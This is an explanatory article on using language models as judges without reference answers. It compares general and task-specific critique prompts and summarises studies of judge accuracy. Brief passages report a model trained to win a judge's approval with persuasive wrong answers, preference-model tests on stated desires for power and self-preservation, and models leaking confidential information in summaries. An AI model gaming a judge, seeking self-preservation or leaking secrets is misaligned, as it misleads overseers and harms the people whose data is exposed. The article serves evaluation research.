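# Judging language model outputs without reference answers: general and task-specific critique prompts

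## What an LLM judge does when there is no reference answer

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess another model's output. If the evaluator has a reference answer, meaning a trusted answer to the same task, the judge can compare the output with it. Much of what people ask language models to write, such as a summary of a recent meeting, has no reference answer. The judge then has only the task, the output and any documents that came with the task, and this is called reference-free judging. The evaluator can write a prompt that asks for any fault or one that names the faults they expect. Naming faults may help the judge find them, but it may also make the judge more likely to miss others.

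### Why a model does the grading

A program can grade some outputs without a judge, by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. But a letter or a summary can be good in many ways, so a program has nothing fixed to compare it with. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarisation, count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, so they fail without a reference and often mislead even with one. People can grade open-ended text, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes human annotation as slow, costly and inconsistent between annotators. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge and a group of human annotators answered the same yes-or-no questions about 522 customer-support cases. The judge was about 15 times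 faster, and its labels were closer to an expert auditor's on almost every measure. Developers now use LLM judges' verdicts to compare models, filter synthetic training data, supply rewards in reinforcement learning and monitor products in use.

The usual prompt formats go back to 2023. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and one quality to rate, such as coherence. GPT-4 wrote its own evaluation steps and then filled in a form with a score. On news summaries, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings (1 would mean an identical ranking). The best earlier metric in the comparison reached 0.474, and the ROUGE variants about 0.2 or less. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions ranging from writing to mathematics, and used GPT-4 to grade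 chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. These results are for models that are now long out of date.

### One call, step by step

You et al. write a single call to the judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being judged, C is everything else in the prompt, and ŷ is the verdict.

The judge's prompt starts with the request that the first model received. Without it, the judge cannot tell whether a two-line answer is careless or exactly what the user wanted. Next comes any source material, such as the article behind a summary or the passages that a search system retrieved before answering. Instructions follow on what to look for and how to format the reply. The judge reads all this together with the output and writes a short critique explaining what is wrong or right. It ends with a verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a score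 or a list of faults. A program usually extracts the verdict, while the critique is for people who want to check the verdict or a model that has to revise the output.

Not every judge follows the whole sequence. The MT-Bench prompt for a single answer requires a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, while the G-Eval form for coherence requires only a score. Liu and colleagues noticed that models tend to return whole numbers and to favor one of them, such as 3 on a scale of 5, so many outputs tie. To break these ties, they multiplied each possible score by the probability the model gave it and added up the results. If a model gives a 3 a probability of 60% and a 4 a probability of 40%, the final score is 3.4.

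Developers also leave out parts of C, which limits the errors the judge can detect. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a simple case. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not establish the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a price range per square foot. An ordinary judge has only its prompt and what it learned in training, but a survey by You and colleagues covers a newer kind that fetches documents or runs code before it decides.

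### Scoring one output or comparing two

A judge can assess one output by itself or compare two outputs for the same task and pick the better one. Comparison is more sensitive to small differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it recovered preferences that the separate scores did not show.

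Some of those preferences may be noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports average score gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 for two small OpenAI models, neither statistically significant. The same models still picked winners when they had to compare outputs, and on many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner changed between runs. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, since 100 outputs make 4,950 pairs.

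A more basic problem with using comparisons to detect errors is that the winner can still be wrong. If two summaries both omit a deadline, the judge will still prefer one of them. To detect errors, the judge has to assess each output separately.

### Source material is not a reference answer

Judging still counts as reference-free when the judge has the source material the first model worked from. A reference answer is someone else's attempt at the same task. For example, a judge of meeting summaries may well have the meeting notes but no reference summary.

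A source text and a reference answer support different checks. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, annotators judge separately whether the transcript supports each fact in a generated minute and whether the person who wrote the reference minute thought that fact worth recording. For example, it may be true that the meeting lasted two hours, but the writer may not have thought that worth recording.

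Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when a judge gets one in place of the other. They used news summaries in which human annotators had labelled each sentence correct or faulty, and they varied only what the judge was given alongside the summary. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves unflagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

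| Shown beside the summary | Balanced accuracy | Sound sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 80% |
| Source article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Both | 0.618 | 70% |

The reference did not help, and it undid most of the improvement from the article. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a reference is only one acceptable summary among many, so a true sentence that it omits looks unsupported. The result comes from one judge and one set of articles, and a reference did help on questions with a single right answer. References can also be poor. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human-written reference summaries of meetings scored 80.8 for faithfulness but only 15.1 for completeness.

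Papers can mean different things by "reference", so it helps to check each one's definition. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for instance, counts "task-specific evidence" as reference information, along with reference answers and expert reports.

### A worked example

Suppose a manager gives a model these notes and asks for a summary to send to everyone on the project.

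> Launch stays on 20 June. Tom will book the venue. Priya will send the revised contract to the supplier by Friday. CONFIDENTIAL, managers only: Dana's salary rises to £68,000 in July.

The model writes:

> The launch remains on 20 June, and Tom will book the venue. Dana's salary rises to £68,000 in July.

The summary has two faults. It leaves out Priya's task, and it tells the whole project what Dana earns. The evaluator has no reference summary, so the judge will see the request, the notes and the summary. A general critique prompt asks for any problem, or for overall quality, without naming particular errors:

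> Read the request, the notes and the summary. List every problem that would matter to the person who made the request, and explain each in one sentence. If there are none, say so. Then answer PASS or FAIL.

A task-specific prompt names criteria chosen for the task. A criterion is one checkable requirement or error type, and a set of criteria is a rubric:

> Read the request, the notes and the summary. Answer yes or no to each question, with one sentence of explanation.
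> 1. Does the summary include every action item in the notes?
> 2. Does each action item in the summary have the right owner and, if the notes give one, the right deadline?
> 3. Do the notes support every statement in the summary?
>
> Answer FAIL if any answer is no. Otherwise answer PASS.

The second prompt has the judge check the notes for action items. The notes contain two, and the summary omits Priya's, so the answer to question 1 is no. Under question 3, the judge also checks the sentence about Dana, which passes because the notes support it. A judge that follows this prompt faithfully will therefore record that leak as correct.

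The general prompt leaves the judge to find the faults itself. To catch the leak, the judge has to connect "managers only" in the notes with "everyone on the project" in the request, and nothing in the prompt directs it to that connection or to Priya's contract. It might report both faults or neither, or it might criticize the summary as too short.

The missing task is an anticipated error because a criterion covers it, and the leak is an unanticipated one. The leak would also be anticipated if the evaluator added a fourth question about confidential information. The general prompt has no criteria, so when the two prompts are compared, errors are classified using the task-specific list.

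Both faults have counterparts in published work. The error types in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) include omitting significant decisions or actions, and a checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) asks whether the summary attributes each action item to the right person. A leaked salary doesn't fit these lists well. The salary is accurate, so including it isn't hallucination, and the nearest type in the 2024 list is probably "irrelevance". But models do leak private information. For *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write 20 meeting transcripts in which early arrivals discuss a secret about someone who joins later. They asked models for a summary to send to all attendees and for a list of that person's action items. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, despite instructions to protect privacy.

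### Prompts between the two extremes

The two prompts above are at opposite ends of a scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides this scale into three types of judging. Holistic judging gives one overall verdict, as in MT-Bench. Analytic judging scores several broad dimensions, as in G-Eval. Atomic judging breaks quality into yes-or-no items, as in HealthBench, a benchmark for medical conversations.

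For the meeting summary, a prompt between the general and task-specific extremes might ask for scores on completeness, accuracy and suitability for the readers. Priya's task falls under completeness. The salary falls under suitability, provided the judge interprets the word that way. A broad dimension can cover errors that nobody listed, but it leaves more to the judge's interpretation. Few prompts are completely general. Even the MT-Bench prompt for single answers includes helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

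### Counting hits and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a judge detects errors. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, and the true-negative rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 50 are faulty. The judge flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones.

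| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the judge's 135 flags are correct, a precision of about 30%, even though it correctly passes 90% of sound outputs.

Precision is low because faults are rare. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). With 200 faulty outputs in the 1,000 instead of 50, the same judge would reach a precision of 67%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends comparing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the true-negative rate, because neither rate depends on how common errors are. When faults are rare, reducing false alarms also raises precision more than catching more faults does. In the example, perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to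 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 46%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that look for invented citations, likewise concludes that a checker's fitness for use depends mostly on its false-alarm rate.

Real systems can do far worse than 30%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. On a test set of 2,482 cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. After the team revised the prompts, changed some of the judge models and required repeated runs to agree, 43 of 88 flags were correct (49%).

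Evaluators can count sensitivity per output or per error, and the choice matters for summaries like the one above. A judge that reports only Priya's missing task has caught a faulty output but found only one of its two errors. To count per error, evaluators have to decide whether a complaint identifies the error. Kumar and colleagues tried two rules on the same complaints, from a judge that had not seen the source. The first rule counted a marked error as found if it overlapped with the text the judge quoted, and by that rule the judge found 95% of the marked errors. The second rule had another model decide whether the complaint identified the error, which lowered the result to 65%.

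A single sensitivity figure can also hide a trade-off between catching expected errors and catching unexpected ones. Suppose 35 of the 50 faulty outputs contain only expected errors and the other 15 contain only unexpected ones. One judge flags 34 of the 35 and 6 of the 15. Another flags 28 of the 35 and 12 of the 15. Both catch 40 of the 50, a sensitivity of 80%, but the first misses nine of the outputs with unexpected errors and the second misses three.

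## What the judge loses without a reference answer

A judge can flag an error only if it can tell that something is wrong, even when the prompt names that kind of error. A reference answer makes this easier because the judge can compare the output with it. Without one, the judge has to know the right answer or work it out, so it tends to miss errors it would have made itself.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question about Abigail, who leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and another $9,000 at the end. The correct expense for her 2023 accounts is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total, although she paid only $3,000 that year. A judge that confuses the expense with the payment will pass a response that gives $3,000. With the reference answer, it only has to notice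 that the two figures differ to reject the response.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Experts marked the 1,200 responses, failing any that contained an error. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had itself answered correctly.

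The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the experts when it graded one response at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "Own" means the judge compared the response with an answer it had written itself.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
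| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed with the experts much less on questions the judges could not answer themselves than on questions they could. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's agreement (kappa) on the questions it could not answer from 0.16 to 0.81, which suggests that the judge mainly lacked the answer, rather than that these questions were harder to grade. Some of the figures have margins of error as wide as 0.14. Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, so comparing types of reference within one group of questions is safer than comparing the two groups.

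These judges are old, and current models would probably answer more of the questions correctly. But people also give current models harder work, and the same problem can arise whenever the judge is no better at the task than the model it grades.

### Too lenient or too harsh

On questions with right and wrong answers, a missing reference seems mostly to make judges lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges tended to give wrong answers credit in experiments in three languages. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and people who graded a subset of the answers generally agreed with the changes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), overall ratings from 12 judges also bunched near the top of the scale, probably because most responses look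 good when there is nothing to compare them with.

Judges can also reject correct answers. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge factual questions along with the answers, it wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers. Given the answers alone, it flagged only 20%. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

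### Asking the judge to solve the task first

If the judge compares outputs with its own answer anyway, an evaluator could ask it to write that answer first. Papers often call this answer a self-generated reference. The judging is still reference-free because nobody has checked the answer. In the table above, self-generated references helped little on the questions that GPT-4o, Phi 4 and Yi could not answer.

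Whether the reference is correct matters more than who wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges its expert-checked answers as references. Average agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.69 with human-written answers, and 0.21 with references the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Experts can therefore save some effort by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. Using an unchecked answer as the reference has a further drawback when a model grades its own work. The judges passed their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or only their own answer as the reference.

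Even a judge that can solve a task may not use that ability when it grades. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) covers 11 models and 21 sets of tasks. With ordinary prompts, how well a model answered was only weakly related to how well it judged. The relation was stronger when the model used its own answer as the reference.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a judge can be swayed by an output if it reads it before settling on its own answer. In Zhou's tests, a small model that could solve 93% of a set of school mathematics problems still accepted 72% of wrong answers, even though the prompt told it to recompute the result. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted about 1%. The wrong answers came from a model trained to win the judge's approval, so they were more persuasive than ordinary mistakes.

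In commit-first judging, the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts an output only if the two match. It can therefore pass a wrong output only by making the same mistake. If the judge correctly solves a share *a* of the questions that the outputs got wrong, it misses at most 1 − *a* of the wrong outputs, so its sensitivity is at least *a*. For example, a judge that solves 93% of those questions misses at most 7% of the wrong outputs. If the judge is usually wrong, this guarantee is weak, and the judge will also reject many correct outputs.

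*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows what can happen when the judge is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Half of each solution's score came from the judge and half from a set of tests. A program kept the two best solutions from each batch as the starting point for the next, until there were 96 solutions. A separate set of hidden tests showed which solutions were correct.

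One task was to merge overlapping intervals. With an ordinary judge prompt, 90 of the 96 solutions in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning solution merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Opus found the line responsible, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When Opus had to commit to its own solution before judging, high-scoring failures fell to zero in both runs.

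On another task, reading durations from text, high-scoring failures rose from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75 when Opus committed to its own solution first. Its solution accepted badly formed durations, so other solutions with the same fault matched it.

Gozel suggests testing the judge before relying on the method, by asking it to solve the tasks itself and scoring its attempts against tests it has not seen. For Opus, three attempts at each of the four tasks took 12 calls and cost about 15 pence. Opus never solved the duration task and solved the interval task only once. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task every time. As a judge with the ordinary prompt, it gave high scores to only 4 faulty solutions out of 96. A model's general ability may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can judge a particular task.

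The study is small, its judges all come from one company, and only two of its four tasks produced high-scoring failures. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, reports that the check predicted where committing to a solution first would help. The interval task supports this only weakly, because Opus failed it in two of three attempts during the check and might easily have committed to a wrong solution in the main experiment. The check also requires some way to mark the judge's attempts, so for work without automatic tests, somebody still has to know the right answers for a sample of tasks.

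### When a reference is hard to get or use

Each question and answer in the finance set took the professionals about an hour to write and verify. That may be reasonable for a fixed benchmark, but a product that summarises meetings receives new notes all day. Using a model to write the references is cheaper but riskier. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

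A reference also works best when there is only one right answer. It did not help Kumar and colleagues' judge with news summaries, but it raised the same judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on factual questions with a single answer. Background information containing the answer raised balanced accuracy to 0.852. The comparison somewhat favors the reference, because a correct answer repeats it and is easy to recognise.

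References can still help in judging open-ended work if the prompt explains how to use them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two outputs and compared their choices with people's. The tasks included general instructions, conversations and summaries, and GPT-4o wrote most of the references. With a basic prompt and no reference, the models matched the human choice 72.3% of the time. With a reference and detailed guidance on using it, they matched it 79.1% of the time. Weaker judges gained the most. Agreement rose from 60.1% to 77.5% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 85.2% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 70B.

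The reference helped even on summaries, where accuracy rose from 70.2% to 74.5%. This does not necessarily contradict Kumar and colleagues. If a judge unfairly penalises true statements that the reference omits, it may mark down both outputs in a pair and can still pick the better one. But a judge that checks sentences one by one would wrongly flag each of those statements.

Verdicts made with reference answers were also better training data. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on its own verdicts. It scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, after training on verdicts made with references, and 67.5 after training on verdicts made without them.

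Judges do not always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. On science questions, replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

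A judge that ignores a true reference, for example because the facts changed after its training, is more worrying than one that ignores a false reference, which may be what the evaluator would want. Two findings reduce this worry: Lee and colleagues saw smaller losses on facts that change quickly, and human references in the finance study raised agreement most on the questions the judges had got wrong.

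### What this means for prompts

A prompt can direct the judge's attention and make it use knowledge it has, as committing first does, but it helps much less when the judge lacks that knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues repeated their single-response grading with a reworded prompt and found no meaningful change. Shi and colleagues tried seven prompts without an outside reference, and average accuracy stayed between 71.2% and 74.6%. One of these prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two had the judge write its own reference. Two earlier prompts that supplied GPT-4o's reference with little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, so the gain to 79.1% depended on both the reference and the instructions.

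Kumar and colleagues found a similar division for source material. They gave a judge 166 answers that a model had written from retrieved passages, and varied the rest of the prompt. Adding the passages raised the share of errors the judge found by about 32 percentage points. Defining what counted as an error reduced false alarms by about 3.6 per sound answer but did not help the judge find more errors. They made this comparison after a broader prediction had failed, and they tested only one judge, so the exact split may not hold elsewhere.

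For the meeting summary, a question about deadlines can help because the judge can find the deadlines in the notes. For Abigail's lease, an instruction to check the expense calculation does little if the judge does not know how to calculate the expense. The evaluator could let the judge look up the accounting rule, or write "the expense is $7,875" into the rubric, which would put part of a reference answer in the prompt.

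## General critique prompts: asking the judge to find any fault

Because a general critique prompt doesn't specify which errors to look for, the judge can report faults the evaluator never thought of. The judge also has to choose where to look and when to stop, and it often stops too soon.

### From the request to the verdict

The prompt first asks for problems. The judge describes each one in its own words, says where it is and rates how serious it is. The location lets a reader check the complaint quickly, and the severity rating keeps a clumsy phrase from counting as much as a missed deadline. The verdict comes last so that it can follow from the list. For the meeting summary in the first section, the prompt might read:

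> Read the request, the notes and the summary. List every problem you find. For each one, quote the passage, or write "missing" if the summary leaves something out. Explain in one sentence why it matters to the person who made the request, and rate it minor, major or critical. If there are no problems, say so. Answer FAIL if any problem is major or critical. Otherwise answer PASS.

A judge might return this list and answer FAIL:

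| Passage | Problem | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana's salary rises to £68,000 in July" | The notes restrict this to managers, but the whole project will read the summary. | Critical |
| Missing | Priya has to send the revised contract by Friday. | Major |
| "Tom will book the venue" | The summary should say when. | Minor |

The third complaint is mistaken because the notes give no date for the booking. It is minor, so it does not affect the verdict.

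Severity matters more when the output is long. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged at least one in 99.2% of them, so a rule that rejected every flagged paper would have rejected nearly all. In 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, it rated a mistake as potentially substantive, meaning it might change a result or mislead a reader. These ratings are less certain than the flags. Of 263 mistakes that human reviewers confirmed, GPT-5 rated 76 as substantive and the reviewers rated 86, but both gave that rating to only 62.

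The evaluator can also split the work between two calls. In the same study, GPT-5 listed the mistakes in one call, then in a second call rechecked each of them, removed likely false alarms and rated the severity of the rest.

### Reaching errors that nobody listed

Bianchi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and contradictions, without telling it what might be wrong with any particular paper. One paper said that a dataset contained 30 million pairs of items. GPT-5 objected that the real number was about 300,000, which it must have learned in training because it had no search tool. In another paper, it rejected a claim about multiplying two matrices that was false, though it would have been true of ordinary numbers. An evaluator is unlikely to have thought to ask about either mistake.

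*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether one broad instruction covers behaviours it does not name. In Constitutional AI, a model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Its choices train a preference model, which scores new responses. One set of principles targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The other set contained nine wordings of an instruction to pick the response that was better for humanity. Kundu and colleagues applied both sets to the same questions and responses, so only the principles differed. They then tested the resulting preference models on nine related traits, with about 1,000 questions per trait.

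The specific principles did somewhat better overall, although the general ones came close on most traits. The exception was a stated desire for self-identity, where the general principles led to the safer answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity than the others do. The general principles did better at recognising ordinary harmful responses, which neither set named. A version trained on a wider range of questions beat a preference model trained on people's judgments of harm.

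Training on the specific principles also generalized to some faults they did not list. The resulting preference model gave lower scores to expressions of narcissism and psychopathy with reasonable accuracy.

This is only limited support for general prompts. The model always chose between two responses and never had to find a fault in a single text. Several of the nine wordings also mention the AI's "own interests" or risks to the human race, which gives the model a hint about the traits being tested. On those traits, the general principles worked only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and not in one with 52 billion. Kundu and colleagues warn that a broad principle leaves the model to interpret it and can fail in unpredictable ways. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias may be hard to notice before people start using the model.

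### Why the judge misses faults it could find

A judge asked to find any fault can make two or three reasonable complaints and stop without checking the deadlines, for example, whereas a checklist requires it to answer every question. Complaints about length or wording are easy to make because they require no calculation or comparison with the source. Vague remarks such as "this could be clearer" are even easier to make, and they are hard to prove wrong. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers, the model that checked the reviewers' complaints tended not to reject generic ones. The measured rate of invented faults may therefore be low partly because the complaints are vague.

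Some of these limits were already visible in 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People who saw eight of the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but reports of major and critical flaws also rose. To check whether the extra complaints were real, the researchers asked writers to hide a flaw in some summaries. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged about the same share of all complaints to be valid in both cases, 71% and 73%.

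Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell that a summary is flawed without being able to explain why. They had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model estimated which summary was less likely to have a flaw. In the second, it criticised both, people rated the severity of the valid criticisms, and the summary with the milder criticism won. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. The estimates may have relied partly on clues such as writing style, and critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Still, an evaluator who collects only written critiques may miss some flaws that the judge can detect.

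A judge can find an error and still leave it out of its critique. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system that keeps a log while it investigates a paper. The system noted some planted errors in its log but did not mention them in the final review.

Missing content is particularly hard for a judge to notice because there is no passage to object to. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers, and every system it tested struggled with omissions. In one case, the altered paper no longer stated that it reported all the measures the researchers had taken. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but nothing in the text prompts the question. Saunders and colleagues' model mostly complained about missing content, but it could compare each summary with the original text. A judge of meeting summaries can make the same comparison, since Priya's task is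 in the notes.

### More complaints find more errors and invent more

One remedy is to make the judge keep looking for faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT learned to write the kind of critique they preferred. In each critique, it quotes passages from the code and comments on what is wrong with them.

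CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial objections. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search. A program makes the critic quote another passage and comment on it, tries several continuations, and keeps the most promising. After producing 28 candidate critiques, it selects the one with the highest value of

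r + λn

where r is a second model's estimate of how highly people would rate the critique, n is the number of passages quoted, and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique has r = 2.0 and quotes two passages, and another has r = 1.4 and quotes five. With λ = 0.1, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With λ = 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training models. People working with CriticGPT improved on the trade-off, because they found about as many problems as the critic alone and kept fewer false ones.

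The study also tested CriticGPT on errors that nobody had planted, using answers from ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless. Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked such answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from reviewers trusting the critique, and most of CriticGPT's flags led to no such change. Even so, a general critic found serious errors that the first annotator had missed, outside the area it was trained on.

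### Strong models that missed most errors

CriticGPT was specially trained, but most evaluators prompt an existing model. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models this way on ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 that experts labelled for errors. The responses come from three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets certain requirements, checking every part of a claim against some evidence, and answering factual questions while recognising those that contain a false assumption.

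The judges received the same general prompts for all three tasks. Kamoi and colleagues averaged the results over four versions of the prompt. The table shows sensitivity on GPT-4's responses, with precision in brackets.

| Judge | Mathematics problems | Claims and evidence | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 75% (73%) | 83% (62%) | 79% (65%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36% (95%) | 39% (78%) | 26% (75%) |
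| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 60% (89%) | 12% (95%) | 13% (88%) |
| Human experts | 82% (100%) | 96% (96%) | 86% (95%) |

Llama 2's high sensitivity means little, because on two of the tasks its precision was hardly better than chance. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so flagging responses at random would give a precision of about 62%. GPT-4's flags were usually right, but on those two tasks it missed almost nine out of ten faulty responses. GPT-4 did much better on Llama 2's responses, where its sensitivity was 87%, 55% and 62%. This fits judges' tendency to miss errors they would make themselves.

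Kamoi and colleagues found that asking a model several times, taking a majority vote among models and adding written evaluation steps did not improve error detection. Judges flagged more responses when asked to "detect errors" than when asked whether the response was valid, but such wording changes had little effect on the strongest models. Even when open models correctly flagged a response, their written explanations were often wrong.

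### What later models find

Models from 2025 do much better. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that models planted in scientific papers, excluded errors that were too easy to find. This left only 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 39% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test was lenient, because it counted an error as found if the model quoted roughly the right passage, whatever reason it gave.

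To measure sensitivity, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and GPT-5 found 60% of them. To measure precision, they chose 60 published papers in which GPT-5 had flagged something potentially substantive, and checked all 316 mistakes it reported. They confirmed 263 as real, a precision of 83%. One of these invalidated three of the four main theoretical results in its paper. Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text, such as a lost square-root sign. The researchers did the checking themselves, and their sample left out papers without a potentially substantive flag. But nobody had listed the mistakes in the published papers beforehand, so this is good evidence that a general critic can find errors that earlier readers overlooked.

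Systems that write full paper reviews can do far worse. *ProReviewer* tested several on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. Three systems that prompted a large open model mentioned the error in 15% to 21% of cases, and ProReviewer did so in 27%. These systems used different models from the GPT-5 checker and were tested on different errors, so the figures do not show how much the prompt contributed. One likely reason for the lower rates is that a full review also has to discuss matters such as novelty and clarity, which leaves less room for checking results.

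Automated full reviews can still find more flaws than human reviews do. In *PRISM*, Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, while human reviews found 31%. At least 4% of Reviewer2's complaints were invented, as were at least 16% of those from another system, CycleReviewer.

Comparing a general critic's complaints with a fixed list of known faults can make the critic look worse than it is. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations a paper does not admit. Its developers examined 100 of its complaints that matched nothing on their list. Of these, 13 were wrong, 20 repeated limitations the paper already stated, 40 were too specific to match an entry, and 27 were plausible points that the list lacked. The developers were judging their own system, so the count of plausible points may be too high.

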